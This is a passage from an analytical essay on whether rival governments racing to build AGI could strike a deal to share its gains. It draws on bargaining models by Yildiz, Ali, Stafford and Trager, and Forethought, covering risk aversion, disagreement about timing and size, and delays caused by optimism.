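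At even odds of ending up with 10,000 units or 1, a government that races gets about 5,000 on average. It would value a guaranteed 100 units equally (the gamble's certainty equivalent), because 100 is halfway between 1 and 10,000 on the logarithmic scale. Each government would therefore accept as little as 100 units, leaving 9,800 to bargain over, even though racing in this model destroys nothing.

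More generally, a government with a chance p of winning has a certainty equivalent of 10^(4p). At odds of 90 to 10, 60 percent of the total is left to bargain over. At 99 to 1, only about 9 percent is left, because the favourite demands at least 91 percent. A deal always exists if the governments agree on the odds, and Forethought uses this model to argue for making deals early.

Forethought's deals don't depend on states disagreeing about the odds, but the model can include such disagreement if each state uses its own estimate of p. If two states are each 80 percent sure of winning, each has a certainty equivalent of about 1,585, or 16 percent of the total, so both would accept any split that gives each of them at least that much. Two risk-neutral states with the same 80 percent confidence could not agree on any split, even if racing would destroy a fifth of the gains.

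An even split fails once either state puts its own chance of winning above about 92.5 percent. If the two states are equally confident, every other split fails at that point too. If one is less confident, an uneven split can still work when the other's confidence is slightly above that level. For example, a leader that was 95 percent sure of winning would demand 63 percent of the total, and a follower would accept the remaining 37 percent if it put its own chance no higher than about 89 percent.

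These results depend heavily on the logarithmic scale. In a simpler example, Forethought values resources by their square root, so that four times as much is worth twice as much. This scale is still risk-averse, but much less so than the logarithmic one. For the prizes of 10,000 and 1, the table shows the highest chance of winning that each of two equally confident states can assign itself and still accept an even split, under both scales and under risk neutrality. These limits are calculations from the model, not published results.

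| How the states value resources | Racing destroys nothing | Racing destroys a fifth |
|---|---|---|
| By the expected amount (risk-neutral) | 50% | 62.5% |
| By the square root | 70% | 79% |
| By the logarithm | 92.5% | 95% |

Switching from risk neutrality to the logarithmic scale raises the limit on how confident both states can be and still agree, and it does so far more than losing a fifth of the gains to racing. On the square-root scale, however, the two states that are each 80 percent sure of winning still cannot agree.

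### Which attitude fits a government?

The case for caution is strongest if losing would end a state's independence. *The Manhattan Trap* assumes that states put survival and security first, and such a government would give up a lot of expected wealth to guarantee both. Even a government that cared only about living standards might see little difference between being five hundred and a thousand times richer.

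But a government may care more about its rank than its resources. An even split would make both states immensely rich but leave each facing a rival as strong as itself. A leader who valued primacy above wealth might see that as a defeat and act closer to risk-neutral, or even seek risk. Governments have never faced a choice like this, so their attitude to it is a guess. Most would probably be more cautious than the risk-neutral model assumes, but a logarithmic scale with a prize 10,000 times the loser's share implies extreme caution.

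Caution also helps only if the deal is safer than the race, because a cautious state will reject a weak guarantee. Suppose a state thinks there is a 20 percent chance that its rival will take everything despite the treaty, leaving it with 1 unit. On the logarithmic scale, an even split is then worth about 910 units to it instead of 5,000. If the state is 80 percent sure of winning the race, it would rather race, because it values the race at 1,585.

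The amount left for the loser matters just as much. If the total stays at 10,000 but the loser gets 360 units instead of 1 and the winner gets the rest, two states that are each 80 percent sure of winning demand about 5,000 each on the logarithmic scale. Leaving the loser less than 4 percent of the total therefore closes a contract zone that covered more than two thirds of the total when the loser got 1 unit. If racing would also destroy a fifth of the gains, a deal remains possible whatever the loser keeps, but the zone can shrink to about 3 percent of the total.

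For risk-neutral states, a better outcome for the loser makes agreement easier because it reduces what they are competing for. For highly cautious states, it can make agreement harder. They agree mainly because they fear ending up with almost nothing, and a modest payoff for the loser removes much of that fear while leaving most of the gains to compete for. Fearon's view that a nuclear-armed state would survive coming second makes a race look less dangerous, but two governments confident of winning might have less reason to avoid a race if they believed it.

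## Does disagreement about the size or date of the gains block a deal in the same way?

Two states can disagree widely about the size of the gains and still agree on what percentage each should get. Agreeing on a fixed sum of money is much harder. Disagreement about the date is a greater threat to a deal, because a government that expects AGI late may also expect to have caught up with its rival by then.

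### A percentage or a price

As an invented example, suppose both states give the leader a 70 percent chance of winning a race and expect racing to destroy a fifth of the gains. The leader would then accept no less than 56 percent of the gains (70 percent of the remaining 80), and the follower no less than 24 percent. These minimums are the same whether a government expects the gains to total 20 or 100, because a larger total raises the value of the deal and the value of racing in the same proportion. Any split that gives the leader between 56 and 76 percent is therefore acceptable to both states, even if they disagree about the total.

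Suppose the leader offers the follower a fixed sum to stand down and keeps all the gains itself. A leader that expects gains of only 20 would get 11.2 on average by racing, so it will pay at most 8.8 to avoid the race. A follower that expects gains of 100 will want at least 24, so they cannot agree. If the two swapped beliefs, they could easily agree on a sum.

| Leader expects | Follower expects | Most the leader will pay | Least the follower will accept | Sale possible? |
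|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 44 | 24 | Yes |
| 20 | 100 | 8.8 | 24 | No |
| 100 | 20 | 44 | 4.8 | Yes |

The follower is selling its chance of winning. A sale works when the state that expects large gains is the buyer, but can fail when that state is the seller, because it may want more than the sceptic will pay. With these odds, moderate disagreement doesn't prevent a sale unless the follower's estimate of the total gains is more than 1.83 times the leader's. If the follower had only a 10 percent chance of winning, the limit would be 3.5 times, because the leader would mostly be paying to avoid the damage of a race.

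In principle, a follower that believed in large gains could pay a sceptical leader to stand down instead. It would pay up to 76, and the leader would accept 11.2. But the leader would have to give its rival a monopoly based on its own forecast that AGI will disappoint, and the follower would have to raise the money before the gains existed. The leader might also suspect that the follower knew something it didn't.

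*The IAEA Solution*, a preliminary paper by Stafford and Trager (2022), reaches a similar conclusion, although the leader in its model compensates the follower with technology. Two states make discoveries at random until one reaches transformative AI, and the leader can share some of its older discoveries if the follower stops its research. In one numerical example, the leader will share only if the follower is at most two discoveries behind, while the follower will accept only if it is at least two behind, so a deal is possible only at a gap of exactly two. When losing the race does a quarter as much harm, the follower accepts at any gap but the leader never shares.

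The two states in the model always have the same beliefs, but combining the two cases suggests that a leader that thought the stakes were high could reach a deal with a sceptical follower, while a sceptical leader would pay nothing.

### When percentages depend on the total

A state's reservation share, the smallest share it would accept, is independent of the total only if the state cares about the average amount it can expect to receive. Forethought's logarithmic model leaves the loser with 1 unit. In that model, a leader with a 70 percent chance of winning would accept about 6 percent if it believed the total would be 10,000 units, but would require about 25 percent if it believed the total would be 100. A follower with a 30 percent chance would require about 4 percent of a total it believed would be 100. These figures are calculated from the model and are not published results. Even if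 both states expected the smaller total, they would still have about 71 percent left to bargain over.

A sceptical follower that thinks AGI will spread the way electricity did may also expect to keep more if it loses, say 30 percent of whatever survives the race. Its reservation share then rises from 24 to about 34 percent. If the leader expects the winner to take everything, it still needs at least 56 percent. A deal remains possible, but the contract zone shrinks from 20 points to about 10.

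Dividing the gains by percentage can fail altogether when each state has its own programme and expects that programme to be the valuable one. *Bargaining over Risky Assets* (Yıldız, 2002) gives an example with two cautious owners, each with one asset. Each is practically certain that a coming signal will show that its own asset is worth 16 and that the other's has equal odds of being worth 9 or nothing. The owners can trade only shares in the assets and a fixed transfer. Neither will give up part of what it sees as a sure 16 for part of a gamble, so the best contract of this kind is no trade, and they put off agreement until the signal arrives.

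Two governments that proposed to exchange shares in their national AI programmes could have the same difficulty, because each would think it was giving away part of the winning programme for part of the losing one. They could still agree on percentages of the combined gains if they agreed on the odds of winning, but not if each was confident enough that its own programme would win. The examples above avoid this problem because the two states disagree only about a common total.

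### The price of joining

Many proposals ask members to contribute money as well as share the proceeds, and a fixed contribution makes the expected total matter again. Suppose the leader offers the follower 44 percent of the gains, the most the leader can give up, in return for a contribution of 10. A follower that expects gains of 20 would receive 8.8 but give up a chance of winning worth 4.8, so it would pay at most 4 and would refuse the offer. A follower that expects gains of 100 would pay up to 20.

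Offering the sceptic a larger stake doesn't solve the problem. A contribution of 10 is half of the gains the sceptic expects, so it would need a 74 percent share to join. The leader expects gains of 100, so the same contribution is worth only a tenth of the total to it, and it could raise its offer from 44 percent to only 54 percent.

Under Forethought's design for an international project, the founders invest in proportion to their equity. Forethought expects the largest training run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade if current trends continue. If the project raised that amount, the eight founders other than the United States would owe $150 billion for their combined 15 percent. A government that expected the project to earn less than $1 trillion would expect to lose money whatever the size of its stake, though it might still join for security or influence.

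Under the design, the project sells some of its equity in stages to pay for successive training runs. A sceptical government could wait to see the early results before buying, though it would probably pay more if they were good. The project also reserves 10 percent for countries that agree to restraint, without requiring them to invest, and divides half of it equally among them and half by population. If every country qualified, China, with about a sixth of the world's people, would get roughly 1 percent of the project. That could satisfy a country with no prospect of building AGI, but a serious rival would want far more.

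### When the date changes the odds

If governments disagree only about when AGI will arrive, the effect is like a disagreement about size. At a discount rate of 5 percent a year, gains of 100 are worth about 86 today if they arrive in three years and about 30 if they arrive in twenty-five. The reservation shares stay at 56 and 24 percent because waiting reduces the value of the deal and of racing by the same proportion. But a contribution due today is harder to agree on. A follower that expected AGI in three years would pay up to 17 for a 44 percent stake, while one that expected it in twenty-five would pay at most 6.

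This reasoning assumes that AGI arrives on the same date with or without a deal. If a joint project took five years longer than a race, the same discount rate would reduce the joint gains from 100 to 78. Racing would still be worth 80 to the two states together, so they would have no reason to cooperate even if they agreed about everything. At a discount rate of 1 percent a year, the delay would reduce the joint gains only to about 95.

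Standing down can also cost the follower income. In Stafford and Trager's model, ordinary AI advances bring returns every period, long before anyone reaches transformative AI. If these advances are valuable enough, the states cannot reach a deal, whatever the gap between them. A follower that expected ordinary AI to be profitable for decades before AGI arrived would see restraint as giving up a lot of income for a distant benefit.

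Disagreement about the date does the most damage when the date affects who is likely to win. Suppose both governments agree that the leader has an 80 percent chance of winning if AGI comes soon, but only an even chance if it comes late, because the follower will have had time to catch up. The leader is sure AGI will come soon, so it puts its own chance at 80 percent. The follower is sure it will come late, so it puts its own chance at 50 percent. If racing would destroy a fifth of the gains, the leader demands 64 percent of the original total and the follower demands 40 percent. These demands add up to 104 percent, so no split can satisfy both. Because the governments agree about the odds for each date, a contract with terms tied to the date could bridge the gap.

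A little uncertainty about the date can make this deal possible. If the leader thinks an early date is 90 percent likely and the follower thinks it is 10 percent likely, their combined demand falls to about 99. But when the date has a larger effect on the odds of winning, a smaller disagreement is enough to block a deal. If an early date gave the leader a 95 percent chance of winning, a deal would be possible only if the two governments' estimates of the likelihood of that date differed by no more than 56 percentage points.

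The same disagreement helps a deal if the beliefs are reversed. A leader that expects AGI late will worry about losing its lead and put its own chance at 50 percent, while a follower that expects AGI soon will put its own at 20 percent. Together they demand only 56 points, which leaves a contract zone of 44. In the common account of American and Chinese beliefs, the leader expects AGI soon and the follower expects slower change, which is the harmful order.

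### Shares, cash, chips and market access

A leader can offer a follower many things besides a percentage of the gains. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning et al., 2025) groups these into resources for building AI, access to finished systems, and money. The paper is mainly about poorer countries, but it also suggests that a credible promise of benefits could persuade a state that is behind to stop racing. Whether an offer would work depends partly on whether its value to the recipient rises with the gains from AGI.

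Equity does become more valuable as the gains grow. Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, proposes that AGI companies sell shares worldwide, including to rival governments, with any one country limited to perhaps 20 percent. Some shares could carry a thousand times as many votes as others, so a rival could receive profits without much control. Bostrom argues that this might make rivals somewhat less willing to race. This is plausible because a rival that owned part of the leading company would lose less by coming second.

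Letting a follower buy shares may not stop it from racing as a direct payment would, because the follower has to pay for the shares. Suppose it expects gains of 100 but the market prices the company as if they will be 20. A 20 percent stake would cost the follower 4 and, by its own estimate, return 20, for a profit of 16. It expects 24 from racing, so if it had to choose between the two, it would race. The leader would have to give it shares or raise the limit.

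Dennis and colleagues describe a multilateral version of an "AI Growth Bond" that would let recipients benefit without investing. A public body would buy shares in companies along the AI supply chain and distribute the dividends internationally. They also discuss the Windfall Clause, a proposed commitment by AI companies to donate part of their profits above a very high threshold.

A similar promise between states could suit a sceptical leader and a follower that believed in large gains. A leader that expected total gains of only 20 could promise the follower half of any gains above 50 and expect to hand over nothing. The follower, expecting 100, would value the promise at 25, slightly more than the 24 it could get by racing. If the follower turned out to be right, the leader would have to hand over that 25.

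Cash suits a sceptical follower better than a share of the gains. Dennis and colleagues note that recipients may value it more than an equivalent payment in goods or services, since they can spend it on anything. Cash can also make a deal possible when no percentage split would satisfy both sides. Take the leader and follower whose disagreement about the date led them to demand 64 and 40 percent, and suppose that the leader expects gains of 100 and the follower expects 20. The leader would pay up to 36 for the follower to stand down, and the follower would accept 8. Forethought gives another reason for fixed payments, which applies even when the parties agree about the size of the gains. A cautious party can give up some of a possible windfall in return for a guaranteed minimum, much as a farmer sells wheat before the harvest at a fixed price.

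The date also affects whether cash payments can last. Stafford and Trager find cases in which sharing technology can prevent a race but payments cannot, because the gap between the states keeps growing until the leader no longer needs to pay. The follower foresees this and refuses the deal. These cases arise when ordinary AI advances come quickly but transformative AI is far away. A follower that expected AGI to arrive late would therefore have particular reason to distrust instalments, even if it were happy with the amount. If the leader instead paid all at once, the follower could take the money and continue racing.

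Giving the follower chips compensates it but also raises its chance of winning. If a shipment raised that chance from 30 to 40 percent, the follower's reservation share would rise from 24 to 32 percent. A leader that expected gains of 100 would count this as a loss of 8, on top of the price of the chips, while one that expected gains of 20 would count it as a loss of 1.6. A sceptical leader therefore loses least by offering chips, whereas cash is most attractive to a leader that expects large gains. Dennis and colleagues similarly warn that sharing technology could encourage a race by narrowing the gap between the leader and a state behind it.

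Offering computing power through the cloud reduces the risk, because the provider can later withdraw it. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes that the United States and its allies jointly buy a computing cluster, protect it from espionage by other states, and use it to train an advanced model. Licensed organisations could adapt the model and offer it in their own countries. A rival would get less from this than from owning chips, and would worry more about losing access.

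Access to AI systems is worth most to a government that expects them to transform its economy and doubts it could get them otherwise. Dennis and colleagues point out that benefit sharing may be redundant if markets spread AI quickly anyway. A follower that expected to be able to buy access soon would not give up its own programme to get it. Access to markets for ordinary goods is more like cash, because lower tariffs on cars or steel are worth about the same to a follower whether it expects gains of 20 or 100. Lower tariffs also do much less than chips to help it build AGI.

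## Why would states wait when both know that waiting is costly?

A government that turns down a deal does not have to race to the end. It can resume negotiating next year, as negotiators often do. Yildiz lists several costly delays, including Princeton University's dispute with the Robertson family, in which the university spent more than $40 million defending itself before the two sides settled in 2008.

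If a later deal is possible, a state's disagreement payoff depends on the terms it expects to get by waiting, as well as on how it would do in a race. Two states may therefore both refuse an even split that they prefer to a race, because each expects to get more than half later.

### Why lasting optimism need not cause delay

*Bargaining Without a Common Prior* (Yildiz, 2003) studies two sides who divide a dollar over several rounds. In each round, one side, chosen at random, makes an offer. If the other side refuses, the dollar loses some of its value and a new round begins. The side making the offer has an advantage because the other side will accept a little less to avoid that loss. In the model, making offers represents bargaining power from any source. Each side knows the other's beliefs, but each may expect to make more of the offers than the other side expects it to.

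Let V1 and V2 be the shares that the two sides, by their own beliefs, expect to get if the talks go on to the next round. Let S be the sum of those shares, and δ the fraction of the dollar's value that survives one more round of waiting. The two sides cannot agree today if

δS > 1,

because they would then want more than a dollar between them. If they share the same beliefs, S is 1 and they agree at once. If each is certain of getting everything, S is 2.

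Suppose δ is 0.6 and each side is certain it will make every remaining offer. In the last round, whoever makes the offer can keep the whole dollar, because the other side gets nothing if it refuses. One round earlier, each side expects waiting to be worth 60 cents. Together they want $1.20 from a single dollar, so they cannot agree. In talks with only two rounds, this optimism would cause a delay.

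Yildiz's surprising result appears when the talks are longer. With four rounds, the calculation runs backwards from the last:

| Round | What each side expects from waiting | Total | Deal? | What the side making the offer keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | $0 | $0 | Yes | $1.00 |
| 3 | $0.60 | $1.20 | No | – |
| 2 | $0.36 | $0.72 | Yes | $0.64 |
| 1 | $0.38 | $0.77 | Yes | $0.62 |

In round 2, both sides know that they won't agree in round 3, so waiting would discount the dollar twice. Each will therefore accept 36 cents now. In round 1, each side is still certain that it will make the next offer, but it expects to keep only 64 cents because the other side would hold out for 36. Discounted by one round, 64 cents is worth 38. A dollar is enough to give both sides 38 cents, so they agree immediately, even though both are as optimistic as possible.

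The general rule for a round in which the sides can agree is

S today = 1 + y(1 − δ × S next round),

where y is their optimism about who will hold the bargaining power in that round. The amount in brackets is what they save by agreeing now instead of a round later, and it is all that bargaining power can affect. High expectations of the future make it small. If waiting destroys 5 percent of the value each round and S next round is 1, only 5 cents are at stake. Two sides who are both certain of getting those 5 cents expect a total of $1.05, which is worth just under a dollar one round earlier, so they can agree then too. The same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Yildiz concludes that two sides who will stay optimistic for long enough must agree at once.

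Two states that are each 80 percent sure of winning a race may find no split that both would accept, which seems to contradict Yildiz's theorem. The difference is that a race with a winner ends the dispute, as a court's verdict does. In Yildiz's long negotiation, the bargaining advantage may shift back and forth indefinitely and no single round is worth much, so optimism about each round does little to prevent agreement.

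Yildiz warns that a state that expects to do better alone may wait to leave the talks, however long its rival stays optimistic. He also gives an example with outside options in which the sides still agree immediately. The theorem also fails if the sides expect events to change each other's minds, or if their optimism will suddenly drop. It assumes that each side knows what the other believes. In the model, a more optimistic side gets better terms, so a government whose beliefs were hidden would have a reason to overstate its confidence of winning.

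### A third party at the table

Agreement is less certain with three or more parties. *Waiting to settle* (Ali, 2006) extends the model to groups in which everyone must accept the offer. In one example, three parties have five rounds to divide a dollar, and each is certain that it will make every offer. Each round of waiting reduces the dollar to 57 percent of its previous value.

Working backwards again, we find that the parties cannot agree in round 4, because each wants 57 cents. In round 3 the party making the offer has to give the other two 32 cents each and keeps 35. In round 2 the others expect little from waiting, so they accept 20 cents each, which leaves 60 for the party making the offer. In round 1 each party expects to be the one that gets the 60 cents, so each wants 34 cents now. Those demands add up to more than a dollar, so the parties don't settle until round 2, after losing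 43 percent of the value.

When two parties bargain, a good round to make an offer raises expectations only slightly in the round before, and the effect fades as the calculation moves back through earlier rounds. If there are three or more very optimistic parties, the effect can grow instead, and stalemates then alternate with rounds in which the parties can agree. In a longer version of the same example, they can agree in roughly every other round.

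Ali finds that such delays require the parties' estimates of their own chances of making the next offer to add up to more than 1 + 1/δ. This threshold is always above 2, so two parties cannot reach it. If each round of waiting destroyed 5 percent of the gains, three governments would have to put their own chances at 68 percent on average. Nine governments, the number of founders in Forethought's design for an international project, would need an average of only 23 percent, about twice an equal share. A large group can therefore reach the threshold without any member being very confident. Ali also finds that majority rule may work better than unanimity when the parties are optimistic.

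The delays are expensive only if the rounds are far apart. In Ali's simulations, three parties who each put their chance at 90 percent wait one round, whether that round costs them 10 percent of the value or 30. The more often they could make offers, the closer the total loss would get to zero. By his formula, three governments that met once a year, in talks that could go on for decades, would wait at most one year if each year cost them 5 percent. Having more parties may help explain a missed summit, but it cannot by itself explain a long stalemate between governments whose diplomats can talk every week.

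### Waiting for the date when power settles

A deadline can cause a much longer delay, even between two parties. In *Durability, Deadline, and Election Effects in Bargaining*, Simsek and Yildiz (2014) imagine Ann and Bob dividing a dollar, with no deal possible after a certain date. On that date, any agreement is better than nothing, so they will divide the dollar according to their bargaining power at the time. Each expects to have three quarters of that power.

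In a simple example, two states are dividing a dollar, and each expects to get three quarters of it by waiting until a deadline. If a dollar at the deadline is worth more than two thirds of a dollar now, each values waiting at more than 50 cents today, so no division today can satisfy both. If they stay this optimistic, they settle at the last minute, and both know this from the start. When secrets cause the delay, by contrast, a quick agreement usually remains possible.

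Ann and Bob would also wait if there were no deadline but their bargaining power stopped changing on that date. Whoever was ahead then would stay ahead, so their bargaining power on that date would decide their shares. Simsek and Yildiz call this the durability effect. They give the example of a union and an employer who put off a wage deal until a pending labour law passes, because the law will set their relative strength for years and each side expects the law to favour them.

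An election can have the same effect. Before it, both parties in a legislature may expect to win, and the winner will keep its advantage for some time. Both may be optimistic even if the balance of power has been stable for years, because the election can change it in a day.

As evidence, Simsek and Yildiz count the important laws that the US Congress passed between 1947 and 2012. Congress passed about 25 percent fewer in the two years before a presidential election than in the two years after one. Their theory predicts this pattern, but a new president with campaign promises to keep would produce it too. The theory also predicts a larger drop when the sitting president cannot run again. The drop was 37 percent in second terms and 14 percent in first terms, but with only 30 two-year Congresses to compare, the difference was not statistically significant.

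In this theory, a date matters only if it separates a period when power shifts easily from one when it does not. Simsek and Yildiz find that optimistic parties agree immediately, as in the 2003 theorem, when the durability of power (how long an advantage is likely to last) stays constant. When durability suddenly rises, the wait can destroy up to a third of the prize for parties as optimistic as Ann and Bob, and up to half if each is certain of coming out on top.

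### What another year of racing costs

Ann and Bob could spend their dollar today, but no government can spend the gains from AGI until someone builds it. Whether states sign a deal now or on the day AGI arrives, they would receive the gains only from that day on, so impatience gives neither side a reason to hurry. They lose by waiting because the race destroys part of the gains in the meantime.

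Suppose for now that AGI settles the balance of power when it arrives, and that two states each expect to have three quarters of the power, or a three in four chance of having all of it. Both will then wait rather than make a deal if they expect the race to destroy less than a third of the gains, which is the same threshold as in the lawsuit model.

Suppose the race destroys 5 percent of the remaining gains each year. If both states expect AGI in eight years, about 66 percent of the gains will survive, and the states can barely agree on an even split today. If they expect it in seven years, about 70 percent will survive, and they can no longer agree on that split. On these assumptions, the chance of a deal disappears as AGI gets closer, even if neither state becomes more confident.

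Suppose the leader expects AGI in 3 years, the follower expects it in 20, and each still puts its own chance of winning at 75 percent.

| Leader expects AGI in | Follower expects AGI in | Leader demands | Follower demands | Total | Deal today? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 3 years | 0.64 | 0.64 | 1.29 | No |
| 3 years | 20 years | 0.64 | 0.27 | 0.91 | Yes |
| 20 years | 20 years | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.54 | Yes |

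Disagreement about the date makes a deal possible here, because the follower expects the race to be long and to destroy nearly two thirds of the gains. Expecting a late date may also make the follower more confident of winning, but that barely matters, because the follower would have to be more than 99 percent sure before the two states' demands added up to more than the total.

However, the result is sensitive to the annual loss. At 4 percent a year the demands add up to just under 1, and at 3 percent they add up to 1.09.

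A more serious problem is that the damage may not build up evenly. Rivals pay for the same research twice every year, but they may cut the most corners on safety, or be most tempted to attack, when AGI seems close. A follower that expected seventeen quiet years and then three dangerous ones would expect to lose no more than a leader that thought the dangerous years had already begun, so both would demand 0.64 and the deal would fail. The follower would also see little harm in waiting a few years to find out whether the leader's forecast was wrong. A sceptical follower is therefore easier to bargain with only if it thinks that racing is already causing large losses.

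### Would an AGI lead last?

States have a reason to wait for AGI only if they expect its arrival to settle who is ahead. The strongest argument that it would is that AI might speed up AI research. The first state to build AGI could then improve its systems faster than its rival could copy them, and might become strong enough to stop the rival from trying. Forethought assumes such an outcome in its model of a deal between the United States and China. In that case, the current balance in chips or models would not predict which state would win, however stable it looked.

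There are good reasons to doubt that AGI would bring a lasting, decisive lead on a clear date. Spies might erase the lead, and Fearon doubts that it would be decisive against a nuclear-armed rival. AGI may also arrive as a series of systems, each somewhat more useful than the last. The lead could then change hands several times after the first system that meets someone's definition, so neither government would have a special reason to wait for that system. The race would look more like Yildiz's long negotiation, in which even extreme optimists settle at once.

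Even a temporary lead can cause delay. Suppose that events reset the balance of power every two years on average before AGI, and that each state expects to hold three quarters of the power after any reset. Suppose also that each year without a deal destroys 5 percent of the gains, both before and after AGI arrives. By Simsek and Yildiz's formula, the states will put off a deal if they expect the balance to last more than about seven and a half years on average once AGI has arrived. If they expect it to last four years, they agree immediately. If they expect it to last a century, they become unable to reach a deal roughly six years before AGI arrives, and the wait can destroy 27 percent of the gains. These figures are calculations from the model, not published results.

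Seven and a half years is far longer than the roughly seven months that separate American and Chinese models today, but people who expect an intelligence explosion have a much longer period of dominance in mind. Those who take AGI most seriously therefore have the most to lose from a race, but if they are confident of winning, they also have the strongest reason to delay a deal.

Uncertainty about the date may reduce the delay. Simsek and Yildiz find that parties wait less when a deadline could fall at any time over a long period, because the side that is ahead at the start cannot count on staying ahead until the end and has to compromise. Governments know far less about when AGI will arrive than Congress knows about when it will run out of money. But the governments that have trouble agreeing are the ones that are sure of their own forecasts, and they will act as if the date were fixed.

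### The case for dealing early

Forethought argues that both powers should want a deal as early as possible, even if one is already well ahead. The argument starts from the surplus left to bargain over once each side has received the least it would accept. In Forethought's logarithmic model, with 10,000 units in total, this surplus shrinks faster and faster as the odds become more lopsided.

Suppose both sides agree that the leader has an 80 percent chance of winning, which leaves a surplus of about 8,409. Over the next year, news will move that chance to either 70 or 90 percent, which both sides consider equally likely. The surplus will then be 9,353 at 70 percent or 6,016 at 90 percent, an average of about 7,685. If they wait, they expect to lose more than 700 units of surplus, even if the race itself destroys nothing.

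The leader may still want to wait. Forethought finds that if the sides always divided the surplus equally, the side that is behind would prefer to deal early, while the leader would gain by waiting. But the side that is behind can offer the leader a larger share of today's surplus to compensate for not waiting. Since waiting shrinks the total, some such offer will leave both better off than if they waited.

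The proof assumes that the two sides share one estimate of the odds and that neither expects this estimate to move in its favour. For a single well-informed observer, the second condition follows from consistency. A government that expects to put its chance at 90 percent next year should already put it at 90 percent today. But two governments with different priors can each be consistent in this way and still disagree about which of them the news will favour. Each can therefore expect to bargain from a stronger position next year.

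An invented example using Forethought's model shows how much being ahead could affect a deal. Suppose a milestone next year, such as the first successful training run on a new generation of chips, will show which state is ahead. Both governments agree that whoever reaches it first will have a 90 percent chance of winning, and that they will then make a deal and divide the surplus equally. The state that is ahead will get about 6,989 units and the other about 3,011.

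If both governments think they are equally likely to reach the milestone first, waiting is worth as much to each as a guaranteed 4,587 units. An even split today gives each 5,000, so they should deal now, as Forethought recommends. If each is instead 80 percent sure it will get there first, waiting is worth 5,906 to each. Satisfying both would then take 11,812 units, and no fixed split of the 10,000 available today can do that.

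The governments in this example are extremely cautious. If today were their last chance to make a deal, each would accept as little as 912 units to avoid the race. Their contract zone is huge, but they still do not agree because neither believes that today is the last chance. Both prefer waiting to an even split once each is more than about 60 percent sure of reaching the milestone first. If each were 80 percent sure, another year of racing would have to destroy about 15 percent of the gains for them to settle now.

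Forethought's argument is therefore sound for governments that agree about the odds, and it gives them a reason to act before the odds become lopsided. It is weakest for confident rivals, who most need persuading, because a warning that the surplus will shrink is unlikely to move them if each expects to receive most of what remains.

The two governments might still reach an early deal if the split could depend on what happens later. They could agree now that whoever reaches the milestone first will get 6,989 units and the other 3,011. Each would value this contract as highly as waiting, and they would avoid a year of racing. Yıldız shows more generally that immediate agreement is always one possible outcome if the parties can make every deal that would benefit them both. For that, the two governments would need a milestone they could still use to tell who was ahead after they had stopped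 racing to reach it.

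## Will new evidence bring the two sides together?

When two governments disagree because the evidence is thin, better evidence may well narrow the gap between them. But the prospect of new evidence can delay a deal, because each government expects the evidence to prove it right.

### Waiting to persuade

A government that believes its position is strong should, to be consistent, also expect that coming events will probably show this. It therefore expects its rival to watch those events, change its mind and accept worse terms. The rival expects the same of the first government, so both wait.

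In *Waiting to Persuade* (2004), Yildiz adds this kind of learning to his model of two sides dividing a dollar, in which whoever makes the offer has the bargaining power. He compares it to the Israeli-Palestinian talks that the United States mediated. Both sides learned a little more from each American proposal about which of them the mediator favoured, and each side could hope that the next proposal would favour it.

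In the model, each side begins as if it had already watched n earlier rounds. Suppose n is 10. The leader starts as if it had held the advantage in seven of those rounds, while the follower starts as if the leader had held it in only three. Each therefore expects to hold the advantage 70 percent of the time, and their optimism is 0.4. From then on both see the same rounds and count them in the same way, so after t rounds

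optimism = Δ/(t + n),

where Δ is the initial difference in the count, here 4. After ten rounds optimism has halved to 0.2, whoever held the advantage in them.

When the two sides settle depends on how fast their optimism is falling. Let δ again be the fraction of the dollar's value that survives one round of waiting. Yildiz, whose later survey corrects a mistake in the original proof, shows that the sides cannot settle while optimism is falling by more than 2(1 − δ)/δ per round, and that they must settle by the time it is falling by less than (1 − δ)/δ. If waiting destroys 1 percent of the value each round, these limits are about 0.020 and 0.010. In the example, optimism at first falls by 0.036 per round. It slows to the higher limit after 3.6 rounds and to the lower one after 9.4, so the sides must settle between periods 4 and 9. Working backwards through the model shows that they settle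 in period 7, after losing about 7 percent of the dollar. Yildiz calculates that with other numbers the loss can reach about 17 percent.

Both sides know from the start that they will settle in period 7, and that whatever split they reach then would be worth more if they adopted it immediately. They wait anyway because they disagree about what that split will be.

The two sides are still far from agreeing about their prospects when they settle in period 7. Optimism is then 0.24, and it would take until period 386 to become too small to cause any delay. They settle because neither expects the other to learn much more. Stubborn parties can therefore settle sooner than open-minded ones. If each side began with the same optimism of 0.4 but as if it had watched 40 rounds instead of 10, a few more rounds would barely change its mind, and the two would settle at once. A government gains by seeming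 hard to persuade because its rival then has less reason to wait.

The next table gives results from a continuous-time version of the model in which two states each expect to hold three quarters of the bargaining power. Each year without a deal destroys about 5 percent of the gains. The figures are calculated from the model, not taken from published results.

| Time for optimism to halve | Wait before a deal | Gains lost |
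|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.3 years | 6% |
| 2 years | 2.0 years | 10% |
| 4 years | 1.4 years | 7% |
| 7 years | None | None |

New evidence does little to delay a deal if it ends the disagreement quickly or is too weak to be worth waiting for. It causes the most delay when it changes minds over a couple of years, which is roughly what governments might expect from AI progress.

The lack of delay in the last row depends on bargaining power continuing to shift. If a race would instead decide a winner and destroy a fifth of the gains, the limit on optimism is still 0.25. States that started at 0.4 and learned as in the first example would need six rounds to reach that limit. Stubborn states would need far longer, and the race might end first. In such a dispute, learning can cause delay, but a deal may be impossible without it.

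### An event that may never come

Sometimes the evidence is that nothing has happened. In *Optimal Stalling When Bargaining* (Thanassoulis, 2010), a buyer and a seller negotiate over an asset such as a house while a rival buyer may turn up. In the simplified version that Yildiz solves, a rival's arrival drives up the price until the seller gets the whole gain from the sale. The seller puts a higher probability than the buyer on a rival existing. As time passes and no rival arrives, both come to think it less likely that one exists.

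They put off a deal for as long as

λ(pS − pB)VB > r.

Here λ is the rate at which a rival arrives if one exists, pS and pB are the seller's and buyer's estimates of the chance that a rival exists, VB is the buyer's share under a deal, and r is the rate at which waiting destroys value. The left side is the extra value the two see in waiting because they disagree.

To apply this to AGI, let the leader be the seller and the follower the buyer. In place of a rival buyer, suppose that today's methods may be able to produce AGI, and that the leader will take everything if AGI arrives. If the methods work, AGI arrives at a rate of 0.5 a year, or after two years on average. The leader gives the methods a 90 percent chance of working, and the follower gives them 30 percent. The next table shows what each should believe if AGI does not arrive.

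| Years without AGI | Leader's belief | Follower's belief | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
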